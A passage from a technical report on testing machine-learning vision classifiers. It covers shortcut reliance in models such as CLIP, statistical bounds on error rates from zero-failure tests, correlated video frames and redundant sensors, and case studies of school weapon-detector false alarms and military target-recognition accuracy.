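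These figures describe the algorithms of 2019. Even then, the most accurate ones tended to show smaller differences, and NIST found almost no difference in false matches for some programs that search a whole database. NIST has continued to test new algorithms, so a buyer should look up the current results for the specific product rather than rely on an average for the field.

### Have large pretrained models outgrown the problem?

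The case for large models begins with OpenAI's 2021 comparison of CLIP with an ordinary network, ResNet-101. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but CLIP scored 72.3% on ObjectNet and 60.2% on sketches, while ResNet-101 scored 32.6% and 25.2%. CLIP's advantage came mainly from the kind of pictures in its training data. By 2022, larger models of this type had passed 80% on ObjectNet. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was less affected by spurious cues than linear classifiers were, and that larger versions were less affected still. But it also found more than 220 failures, some of them caused by writing in the picture.

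These shifted tests may be too easy for models trained on web pictures. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) concludes this about the standard benchmarks and suggests that the training data may already contain the test pictures or similar ones. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, add that researchers designed most of the tests around the weaknesses of networks trained on ImageNet.

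Wang and colleagues therefore built CounterAnimal around CLIP's weaknesses. They collected wildlife photographs, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and kept 45 kinds of animal for which one CLIP model's accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees. The next table shows results for four other CLIP models.

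| Network | Training pictures | Usual background | Less common background | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| Medium | 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| Large | 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| Large | 2 billion, carefully filtered | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 |

Five times as many pictures made almost no difference, while a larger network and better-filtered pictures each helped. But the last model still makes about twice as many errors on the less common background. On the bell-curve scale of Miller and colleagues, the gap between the two columns shrinks only from 0.56 to 0.47, so much of the smaller drop is what we would expect from any more accurate model. Wang and colleagues also report that networks trained on ImageNet were less affected than CLIP, but they had selected the animals by a CLIP model's errors, so this is weaker evidence against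 CLIP than it sounds.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, dispute that CounterAnimal measures reliance on backgrounds. They hid groups of image regions from CLIP to find which ones most affected its answer, and counted an error as background-driven if those regions lay mainly outside the animal. Only 6.2% of errors on the easy pictures and 7.3% on the hard ones met this definition, while about 60% were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also argues that backgrounds alone can't explain the gaps.

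The objection is partly right, since the two sets of photographs also differ in pose and distance. But the definition misses one way in which backgrounds matter. Suppose CLIP can't reliably distinguish a ptarmigan from a prairie chicken by shape, and usually relies on snow in the background to identify the ptarmigan. On grass, CLIP may respond mainly to the bird and still misidentify it because the snow is missing. Agarwal and colleagues would count this as a confusion between similar animals, although snow would have prevented it.

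They did find a large effect in their own test. When they used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 kinds of background, CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. They compared the edited images with the unedited originals, so part of the drop may come from damage by the editor. Testing edited copies that kept the usual kind of background would have shown how much.

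A newer study covers a wider range of models and looks at neighbouring objects instead of backgrounds. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured how typical each pair of objects is in COCO, a large set of everyday photographs:

$$\text{typicality}(i,j) = \frac{\ln\big[\,p(i,j)\,/\,p(i)\,p(j)\,\big]}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

Here *p*(*i*) is the share of pictures with object *i*, and *p*(*i*, *j*) is the share with both objects. The result is 0 if the objects occur together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always occur together. If dogs appear in 4% of pictures, frisbees in 2% and both in 0.8%, the typicality is 0.48. The researchers then compared accuracy on each object when it appeared with typical objects and when it appeared with atypical ones, leaving out pictures that contained both kinds.

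Scores were 5.4 to 11.0 points lower when objects appeared alongside things they don't usually appear with. The gap was 9.5 points for a small version of one detector and 5.4 for a larger version. It was 9.5 for CLIP and 11.0 for OpenCLIP, which was trained on about five times as many images. CLIP and OpenCLIP were also trained on different datasets, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantity, but it agrees with the CounterAnimal results.

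To check whether objects with unusual neighbours are simply harder to recognise, Gairola and colleagues generated 5,523 scenes with controlled combinations of objects, including pairs that never occur together in COCO. In an early version of this test, people recognised the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it was alone and 97.3% of scenes where it appeared in one of these unseen pairs. The accuracy of a fine-tuned version of DINOv3, a recent image model, fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. Not all models relied on neighbouring objects, however. Grounding DINO, a detector that takes text descriptions, averaged 93.3 on typical scenes and 90.9 on atypical ones without extra training.

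Pasting cut-out objects into DINOv3's training pictures reduced its gap on the generated scenes from 22.2 points to slightly below zero. On real photographs, the gap shrank only from 5.5 points to 4.1. A team that tests a repair only on synthetic scenes could therefore wrongly conclude that it has solved the problem.

General-purpose models that answer questions about pictures make similar mistakes. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started from errors that OpenAI's GPT-4o made on existing tests and kept 124 that they could trace to a misleading cue, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. Fifteen models scored at most 37.9% on the resulting multiple-choice questions, below the 40.7% expected from guessing, but 64% to 85% on ordinary questions. Because the questions came from one model's mistakes, the results show that other models share them, but not how often they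 occur. Asking GPT-4o to watch for misleading cues raised its score from 16% to 42%. Training another model on pictures with such cues raised its accuracy to 78% on cues it had not seen, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by about 14 points.

Those models are now old. *AdaLoop* (2026) gives October scores for current ones on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as jigsaws and paper folding, in a standard and a shifted version. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the standard version and 80.6% on the shifted one, Gemini 4 Argon 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 71.3% and 48.7%. The best current models are strong at such tasks. The drops are harder to interpret. Nobody had trained these models on the standard puzzles, so the shifted ones may be more difficult in themselves. Puzzle scores are also weak evidence of whether a model recognises a gun in an unfamiliar corridor.

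The evidence favours starting from a large model trained on well-filtered pictures, but fine-tuning it on a team's own data can introduce a new shortcut. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on data with artificial confounds, CLIP's training objective gave no more protection than ordinary supervised training. The team should therefore run its matched and crossed cases before and after fine-tuning. If the difference between them grows from, say, 3 points to 20, the shortcut came from the team's own pictures, and the team can fix it there.

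## How much test evidence supports a claimed error rate

A test on new sites or crossed cases produces a count, such as no misses among 500 guns. The builder wants to make a claim about all future guns, but the true miss rate could still be well above zero. If the trials are independent, a short calculation shows how far above zero it could be. It is much harder to work out how many of the trials are independent and how well they match the conditions of use.

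### The zero-failure bound

If a classifier's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it gets all of *n* independent trials right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Once *n* is large enough to push this chance down to 5%, a classifier with an error rate of *p* or more would rarely pass. A clean test then supports the claim that the rate is below *p*, with 95% confidence. Solving for *n* gives

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{p}$$

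| Claimed limit | Trials without error, 95% confidence | Trials without error, 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 917 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9,206 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 92,099 |

Misses can only be measured on pictures with a gun and false alarms on pictures without one, so the two error rates need separate trials. The 95% means that a classifier with an error rate exactly at the limit would pass the test one time in 20. It is not the probability that this particular classifier is good enough, which also depends on what the team knew before the test.

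Small tests support only weak claims about failure rates. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems, puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 13.9% after 20 flawless trials and 5.8% after 50.

A zero-failure test also rejects many good classifiers. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the true error rate is half that, the classifier has only a 22% chance of getting through 29,956 trials without an error. The team can improve its chances with a larger test that tolerates some errors. If *p*₀ is the limit and *p* is the rate the team expects, a standard formula that Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, applies to AI systems gives the size:

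$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\left(z_\alpha\sqrt{p(1-p)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}\right)^2}{(p_0-p)^2}$$

Here *z*_α and *z*_β are the points on the bell curve for the risks of failing a good classifier and of passing a bad one. With risks of 20% and 5%, they are 0.84 and 1.64. The team then needs about 200,000 trials and can allow up to 12 errors.

The team has to fix the permitted number of errors in advance. If it plans for none but responds to a single error by extending the test to the roughly 47,400 trials that a test with one permitted error requires, a classifier whose true error rate equals the limit passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Sequential tests correct for this, and *Physical AI* mentions one that reduced the number of robot trials by up to 32%.

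*Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) reverses the procedure for software that estimates shoppers' ages. It sets the threshold after the test, just above the highest estimate for anyone under 18, so the software passes by construction. It then measures how many adults the software would let through without a check. In a simulation with 600 people under 18, the threshold was 26.9 years, and 71% of adults got through. The bound still holds for independent draws from the same population, despite the researchers' warning that choosing the threshold afterwards could make the result optimistic. This is because the chance that the highest of *n* estimates leaves more than a share *p* of under-18s above it is also (1 − *p*)^*n*. The bound no longer holds if the team tries several classifiers on the same people and keeps the best.

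### A stop-sign detector that makes some mistakes

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) work through an example in which a car must stop at stop signs on public streets in Germany, and its detector may miss at most 0.2% of them. They require 99.99% confidence that the detector meets this limit and assume a test with 100,000 images of stop signs. A detector exactly at the limit would miss 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 14. The test must therefore allow fewer than 149 misses, so that such a detector has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing.

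This assumes that every label is right. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, in the worst case each wrong label hides a real miss. The test then has to show a miss rate of 0.1% instead of 0.2%, which lowers the permitted number of misses to below 64.

Kläs and colleagues also account for use outside the intended conditions, for example when the car crosses into France or when Germany redesigns the sign. They put this at 0.05% of uses and assume that the detector always fails in these cases. A monitor that flags doubtful answers can make up for some misses. In the example, it catches 85 of about 200 misses, which supports a catch rate of at least 30% at the required confidence. A location check removes most of the cases abroad. The table gives the highest miss rate that the test may leave possible.

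| Included in the calculation | Perfect labels | 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Use outside the intended conditions | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| The same, with the monitor | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| The same, with the monitor and location check | 0.25% | 0.15% |

Label quality has the largest effect in this table, so rechecking labels may be cheaper than collecting more images. The figure for use outside the intended conditions is the least certain because it is based partly on expert judgement.

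The test contains only images with stop signs, so a detector that reports a stop sign in every image would pass it. The team also needs a limit on false alarms and a separate set of images without stop signs to check that the detector meets it.

### Why frames are not independent

The stop-sign calculation treats the 100,000 images as independent. Frames from one video are not independent, because they show the same object in the same light from nearly the same place. If a detector misses a gun in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next.

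The variance of the number of errors measures how much this matters. Suppose a clip has *n* frames, each with error probability *s*, and the errors in any two frames have correlation ρ. Each frame contributes *s*(1 − *s*) to the variance, and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs adds ρ*s*(1 − *s*). The total is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times what independent frames would give, so the clip carries as much information as

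$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent frames. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves this formula for repeated answers from a language model, but it applies to any trials with equal error rates and equal correlations.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 independent clips of 100 frames each, with a correlation of 0.5 between frames in the same clip. Each clip then carries as much information as 100/50.5 = 1.98 independent frames, so the 100,000 frames are equivalent to about 1,980 independent ones. Longer clips would hardly help, because the effective number of frames can't exceed the number of clips divided by the correlation, which here is 2,000. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) shows this limit for a similar case.

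If the detector makes no errors on these clips, treating the frames as independent gives an upper limit of 0.003% on the error rate. Using the effective sample size of 1,980 gives about 0.15%, but this is an approximation and requires an estimate of ρ, which a test without errors can't supply. Counting clips is safer. With no errors on 1,000 clips, we can be 95% confident that the detector would make errors on fewer than 0.3% of such clips. When clips are equally long, the error rate per frame can't exceed the share of clips with an error, so the same limit applies.

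Clips can also be correlated if they share a site, an actor or a day. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated through shared set-ups, operators or continuous operation. A thousand clips from five corridors are therefore closer to five independent samples than to a thousand for estimating how the detector will do in a new corridor.

Assuming independence can also make a system look safer than it is. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) starts from a requirement that limits how often a taxiing aircraft's detector may fail to confirm a certain airport sign to fewer than 2 in 10,000 operations. It then derives the permitted miss rate per image by treating the images as independent. If the aircraft gets ten images and one detection is enough, the detector could miss the sign in 43% of images under this assumption, because 0.43¹⁰ is about 2 in 10,000.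 But if one sign in 1,000 is so dirty that the detector misses it in all ten images, the failure rate is at least five times the limit.

### Counting units in each condition

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show how much the choice of unit can change a result. They studied a car detector for lidar, a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser pulses. The detector rejects uncertain detections and passes the rest to the driving software. The researchers set a limit on the average share of wrong detections among those it passes on. They chose the rejection threshold in one condition, such as clear weather, and tested whether it still met the limit in another, such as rain.

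At a limit of 1%, the zero-failure bound requires 299 independent units per condition to choose the threshold and 368 to test it. One of the two driving datasets, nuScenes, provided 6,019 validation frames, but these came from only 150 recordings of about 20 seconds each, of which 24 showed rain in daylight. Of 240 comparisons, 168 were conclusive when each frame counted as a unit, but only 5 were when each recording did, all at a looser limit of 10%.

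The frame counts were still enough to reveal a problem in rain. At the same threshold, the share of wrong detections rose from about 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. The AUC, which measures how well the uncertainty score ranks wrong detections above correct ones, did not fall (0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain), so a team that checked only the AUC would have missed the increase.

When a threshold met the 1% limit in a new condition, it did so by rejecting at least 71% of the correct detections. A frame counts as having no wrong detections if the detector passes nothing on, so a detector can meet the limit by reporting almost nothing. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second limit, on missed objects.

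A builder who makes the same claim for several conditions also has to divide the 5% risk among them. For ten conditions and an error-rate limit of 1%, each condition needs 528 error-free units instead of 299, for a total of 5,280.

### Weighting the results by expected use

A team has to weight each condition's error rate by how often that condition will occur in use, as with the staged pictures of unlit roads in the rain. In an example from Wiesbrock, the same cat-and-dog classifier scores 94% or 86% depending on the mix of animals in the test, and 90.7% if the tester weights the results by how common each animal is in Germany.

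Real operating conditions have far more than two classes, and most teams have no table of how often each combination occurs. Wiesbrock proposes that modellers specify only how common each value, such as rain, is on its own, and describe dependencies, such as fewer pedestrians in the rain, as simple functions. An algorithm then computes the probability of every combination. The team can use these probabilities to draw test cases or reweight existing results. Ideally, the team keeps dividing the classes until the failure rate is the same throughout each one, but Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly possible in practice.

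Reweighting makes a result less precise. Suppose 900 of 1,000 independent test pictures show daylight and 100 show night, but half the cases in use will be at night. If *p*ₖ is the expected share of condition *k* and *n*ₖ its number of test pictures, and the error rates are similar, the test is worth

$$\frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2/n_k} = \frac{1}{0.25/900 + 0.25/100} = 360$$

pictures drawn at random from the conditions of use.

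The result also depends on the assumed frequencies. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night. If the team expects 10% of pedestrians to appear at night, the weighted miss rate is 1.9%, but if the true share is 30%, the rate is 3.7%. The estimate is off by 1.8 points, which is the error in the frequency (20 points) times the difference between the two miss rates (9 points). Wrong frequencies therefore have little effect on the estimate if the detector's miss rate is similar in all conditions.

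Frequencies can change after a system enters service. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, describe a self-driving fleet in San Francisco whose early test areas had a lower crash rate than the county as a whole. After the commercial launch, the fleet drove more in dense areas, and the baseline risk where it drove was over 30% above the county's.

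A more cautious team can require the system to meet the error limit in each condition separately, so that they don't have to assume how often each condition occurs. The average error rate will then meet the limit for any mix of conditions, as long as the cases within each condition are like those in the test. This also keeps an average from hiding a group on which the system fails, as the overall miss rate hid the failures on the construction worker in the SMIRK tests.

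### Rare objects and false alarms

The frequency of the object itself has an even larger effect on what an alarm means. Let π be the share of clips that show a gun, *s* the share of those in which the detector raises an alarm, and *f* the false-alarm rate on all other clips. The share of alarms that are true, known as the positive predictive value, is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a site has 200 cameras that run for 10 hours a day, and the detector judges each 10-second clip, which makes 720,000 clips a day. Assume that it finds 95% of guns and raises a false alarm on 1 clip in 100,000, and that a gun appears in one clip every 1,000 days. The detector then raises about 7 false alarms a day. Over 1,000 days, it raises about 7,200 false alarms and probably finds the one gun, so about 1 alarm in 7,600 is real.

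| Share of clips with a gun | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| Half, as in a balanced test set | 99.999% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.0% |
| 1 in a million | 8.7% |
| 1 in 720 million, as at this site | 0.013% |

The detector is the same in every row, so a balanced test set can't show what share of its alarms will be true in use. How often guns appear is hard to know, but even if they were 100 times as common as assumed, only 1.3% of alarms would be true.

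Such a detector may still be useful, since a guard can check seven pictures a day. But a guard who has seen thousands of false alarms may stop looking carefully, and a system that locked the doors automatically would lock them seven times a day. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.3 in a billion. Showing this with 95% confidence would take more than 2 billion independent clips without a false alarm.

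### Error rates too low to test

Numbers this large underlie a well-known objection to proving safety by testing. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the zero-failure bound requires 275 million miles without a death to show that self-driving cars are at least as safe. Existing fleets would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to cover the distances in the report. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

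The required distance grows once deaths occur. An example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) implies that a car that is 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive about 5 billion miles, with about 43 deaths, before the data could show that it is safer. Fleets have grown, but in December 2025 Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, wrote that very few companies had driven enough for statistical tests.

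Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that testers should count crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars. About 1 million miles would then be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Counting crashes is a sensible way to get evidence early, but it assumes that crashes are no more deadly than before. A car that rarely hits other cars but sometimes fails to see a pedestrian could have fewer crashes and more deaths.

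A different reply starts from what engineers know before the test. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, let θ be the prior confidence that a car already meets an ambitious goal ε, here a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. They make the most pessimistic assumption compatible with that belief, which is that the car otherwise only just misses the required rate *p*. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the car meets the requirement are at least

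$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\; e^{(p-\varepsilon)n}$$

With a prior confidence of 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, which takes 69 million miles. With a prior confidence of 10%, the car needs 476 million miles, more than in the RAND calculation.

The saving comes almost entirely from the prior. The 69 million miles raise confidence only from 90% to 95%, and an assessor who started at 95% would need no driving. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from simple safety systems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by ordinary means. That seems reasonable for a backup that stops the car, but it helps little with a classifier that must detect the pedestrian.

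Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, propose estimating how often small changes to an input alter a classifier's answer, and weighting these estimates by how often similar inputs will occur in use. This is weak evidence that the classifier hasn't learned a shortcut, such as recognising tanks by the weather, because a slightly altered photograph still shows the same weather.

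Doubts about whether tests are independent further weaken the prior-evidence approach. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that if an assessor starts with too little confidence, a long run of successes can eventually lower that confidence, probably because the run may come from related tests that all happened to be easy. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list message from one of the researchers behind the approach, still describes strong claims as hard to prove.

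### Redundant sensors

Engineers can also combine several detectors, so that the system misses a pedestrian only if all of them do. If two detectors fail independently and each misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrians, the pair misses 1 in 100 million. Engineers could show this with about 37,000 trials without a miss for each detector, instead of 300 million for the pair.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, examined whether neural networks fail independently. If each detector has miss rate *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, the miss rate of the pair is approximately

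$$p_{\text{pair}} \approx \rho\,p + p^2$$

With *p* = 1 in 10,000, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the pair's miss rate to about 1 in a million, 100 times the rate for independent detectors. The researchers measured much higher correlations. Two networks trained on the same handwritten letters had a correlation of 0.71, and training them on separate halves of the data lowered it only to 0.58. For small photographs, the values were about 0.74 and 0.65. Giving the networks different designs made almost no difference. With a correlation of 0.6, the pair would miss about 1 pedestrian in 17,000.

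Training the networks to make different errors could reduce the average correlation to zero but made each network perform worse. Showing them the same three-dimensional digits from different directions, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, though not to the level the calculation requires. These were small tasks, and a camera and a radar differ much more than two views of a digit, so real sensors may do better. Even so, the team would have to prove that the correlation is low. Gottschalk and colleagues show that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, because it depends on how often both detectors fail together, which is the rare event the team hoped to avoid counting.

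Redundancy is still worth having because it can reduce accidents, even if nobody can prove by how much. It probably helps most when the detectors use different sensors and learn from data collected at different sites, which makes them less likely to share a confound.

### A pass does not identify the rule

A test on photographs taken the same way as the first thousand tank pictures can't distinguish the tank rule from the sun rule, however large the test is, because both rules would pass. Drawing the photographs at random from the conditions of use helps only if cases where the weather contradicts the label are common enough to appear in the test. If they make up 1 in 50,000 cases, the sun rule has a 55% chance of making no errors in 29,956 trials. If it makes none, the team would claim an error rate below 1 in 10,000. That claim is correct, since the true rate is 1 in 50,000, but only while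 the relation between weather and tanks stays the same. If the season changes or an opponent starts moving tanks under cloud, the rule could fail most of the time.

Crossed cases are much more informative because the sun rule always gets them wrong. If the classifier makes no errors on 299 independent photographs of tanks under cloud, the team can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of such tanks. No errors on another 299 of empty woods in sunshine would support the same claim about false alarms. The two sets total about 600 photographs instead of 30,000, but they test only the confound that the team thought to reverse.

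## What failures in use show, and how to investigate them

No team can test for every confound, so some errors appear only after a classifier goes into use. Such an error gives the team a case it didn't think to test, but doesn't reveal the cause. The classifier may have relied on a shortcut, or the input may have contained something absent from its training data. The classifier may also have worked correctly while people acted on an old record or overlooked a message. These causes need different repairs, so the team should find the cause before it changes anything.

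### From an error to its cause

The team has to keep the exact video the classifier received, because a screenshot can have a different resolution and compression. The team also needs the score, the threshold, the software version, the camera settings and a log of who saw the alert and what they did. Recorders often overwrite old footage, so the system should save all of this automatically for every alert.

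The next step is to run the same software version on the same input. If the score differs from the original, the fault may be in the software around the classifier, such as the program that resizes the frames. Running a newer version can't settle where the fault was, because it may differ in several ways, as Uber's did after the Tempe crash.

If the error recurs, the team changes one factor at a time, starting from the input that failed. Suppose a gun detector raised an alarm at a pupil holding out a shiny crisp packet. An actor repeats the scene in front of the same camera, 20 times under each condition:

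| Arm | Packet | Alarms in 20 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Outstretched | shiny | 14 |
| Outstretched | matt | 3 |
| Lowered | shiny | 2 |
| Lowered | matt | 0 |

Changing either factor in the top row removes most of the alarms, so both matter. A team that started from the bottom row and added one factor at a time would see only two or three alarms and might conclude that neither factor mattered much.

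The team then looks for the most similar training pictures, using tags or the features of a general-purpose network. Suppose it finds many pistols in outstretched hands and no shiny packets. The detector may have learned that an outstretched arm means a gun, or it may only have lacked examples of shiny packets. To find out, the team can film replica pistols in outstretched and lowered hands. If the detector finds 19 of 20 in outstretched hands but 8 of 20 in lowered ones, it relies on the arm. If it finds nearly all of them in both positions, adding packets to the training data is probably enough.

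The same approach extends to causes outside the training data:

| Cause | Evidence for it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Changing a confound changes the answer, on real guns too | Pictures that break the link |
| Missing data | The training set has few similar examples, and no confound explains the error | Examples of the missing kind |
| Wrong labels | Similar training pictures have wrong or conflicting labels | A clearer rule and new labels |
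| Badly set threshold | Nearly all guns score well above this object | A new threshold, tested on new data |
| Stale record | The classifier's answer fits the picture, but other information was out of date | Dated records and a fresh check |
| Human failure | Someone had the right information, but the action didn't follow from it | A different procedure or display |

A threshold is easy to change, so teams may blame it too often. If the packet scored 0.62 and 98% of guns at that site score above 0.8, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would prevent the false alarm and miss few guns. If the packet scored 0.9, a threshold high enough to reject it might also miss many guns.

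### Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, a gun-detection system raised an alert outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The system, Omnilert, searches footage from existing security cameras. Taki Allen, who was 16, had been eating Doritos with three friends after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the following timeline:

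| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police representative review and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

The police officers had not seen the cancellation. They handcuffed and searched all four teenagers, and some officers had their guns drawn, according to the lawsuit described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026).

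The false alarm and the police response therefore have separate causes. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that Maryland's Inspector General for Education examined both. The inspector attributed the alert to Allen's hand movements, the position of the object and its reflections, not just the packet. The inspector also found that users who enlarged the picture or watched the video on a phone could miss the cancellation message. Weak school procedures then allowed staff to pass cancelled alerts to the police as active threats.

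The explanation of the false alarm is plausible, but it doesn't establish whether the detector used a shortcut. Establishing that would take a controlled test like the one with the actor, and no results from such a test seem to have been published. Omnilert's monitoring staff also looked at the alert and forwarded it. Perhaps the picture was ambiguous, or perhaps they trusted the software, which had put the probability of a gun at 90%, according to the lawsuit. Showing the clip to new reviewers without the score, mixed in with other clips, would help distinguish these explanations.

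The inspector general did not find racial bias in the alert, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. A single alert can't show whether the detector is biased in general. Testing for that would require comparing its false-alarm rates for people with different skin tones in similar light and poses.

The four students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers on 17 November 2026. They want damages and a court order that stops the district and police from using the system until they introduce adequate checks and training. Their complaint alleges that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false. According to the inspector's figures, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded over two years required a call to the police. Out of 1,000 flagged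 objects, about 40 reached the district and fewer than one needed the police. But some of the forwarded alerts were for replica weapons or other objects worth a closer look, so an alert that didn't need the police was not necessarily false. Under a labelling rule that counts realistic toys as guns, an alert about a replica is correct.

These figures also leave out misses, which produce no alert to review. A student injured in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that its system was running but failed to detect the handgun. No court has established this. An investigator would start by checking whether the gun was visible to any camera and how many pixels it covered. If it never came into view, the fault lies with camera placement or with relying on cameras to find hidden guns, and retraining would not help.

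### A clarinet and a Wi-Fi sensor

At Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, a detection system mistook a pupil's clarinet for a gun, and the school went into lockdown. OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School*, an AI-generated summary, describes the lockdown as automatic. A clarinet is a hard negative for a rifle because both are long and dark. But the summary includes no score, video or training data, so we can't tell whether the detector's training data lacked clarinets, the detector relied on how the pupil held the instrument, or its threshold was too low. The system's developers could find out by filming clarinets and replica rifles in the same poses. Whatever the result, an automatic lockdown gives people no chance to correct a false alarm before the school locks down.

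Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tested CurvePoint's Wi-AI, which is meant to find concealed weapons by measuring how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that after months of testing, the system still confused binders, metal water bottles and battery packs with weapons. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the superintendent said the system was "not near 95%", and the school switched it off. CurvePoint's chief executive blamed "environmental challenges" and said the school had been a test site, not an operational deployment.

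The failure shows that collecting data at the place of use isn't always enough, but the published details don't explain it. A metal bottle and a pistol may disturb the signals in such similar ways that the sensor can't distinguish them. In that case more examples can't help, just as more photographs can't separate fighters from herders who look alike. If crowds and doors cause the confusion instead, more varied data might help. CurvePoint could test this by having one person carry each object through an empty entrance and then through a crowded one. Errors in the empty entrance would point to the objects or the sensor as the cause.

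Almost everything pupils carry is harmless, so the weapon examples in the training data have to come from staged trials. If staff carry the weapons after school, the model can learn to recognise adults or a quiet corridor instead of weapons. Nothing published indicates that this happened at Hempfield, but anyone repeating the trial should have the same people carry bottles and replica weapons at the same times.

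### A missile detector that was 90% confident

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports US Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson's 2021 account of a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. It then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Its accuracy was "maybe about 25 percent", but its confidence in its answers was 90%.

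Simpson blamed the training data, which seems right in general. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so we can't tell from the test which change lowered the accuracy. Three factors with two values each have eight combinations, and the published account covers two of them. Testing the new sensor at the old angle with one missile would have been a good first step, because high accuracy there would have ruled out the sensor alone as the cause.

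Simpson gave no number of trials either. Five right answers out of 20 would be compatible with a true accuracy of 9% to 49%, and 50 out of 200 with 19% to 32%. Even 49% is far below 90%, so the mismatch between confidence and accuracy would remain.

Because of this mismatch, people who accept every answer with a confidence above 80% will accept most of such a program's mistakes. Training sets the confidence to match the training data, and nothing forces it to fall when a new sensor produces pictures unlike any in that data.

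### Project Maven's accuracy figures

Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects in drone footage, has more published figures than most military systems. Many come from Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, as reported in two 2026 reviews, Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* and *Point, click, destroy*, and in Manson's interview with The Wire China. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an early figure, and *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises a Bloomberg report from February 2024.

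| Time and place | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017, Middle East | About 80% accuracy after a week | Trajectory Magazine |
| From late 2017, Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
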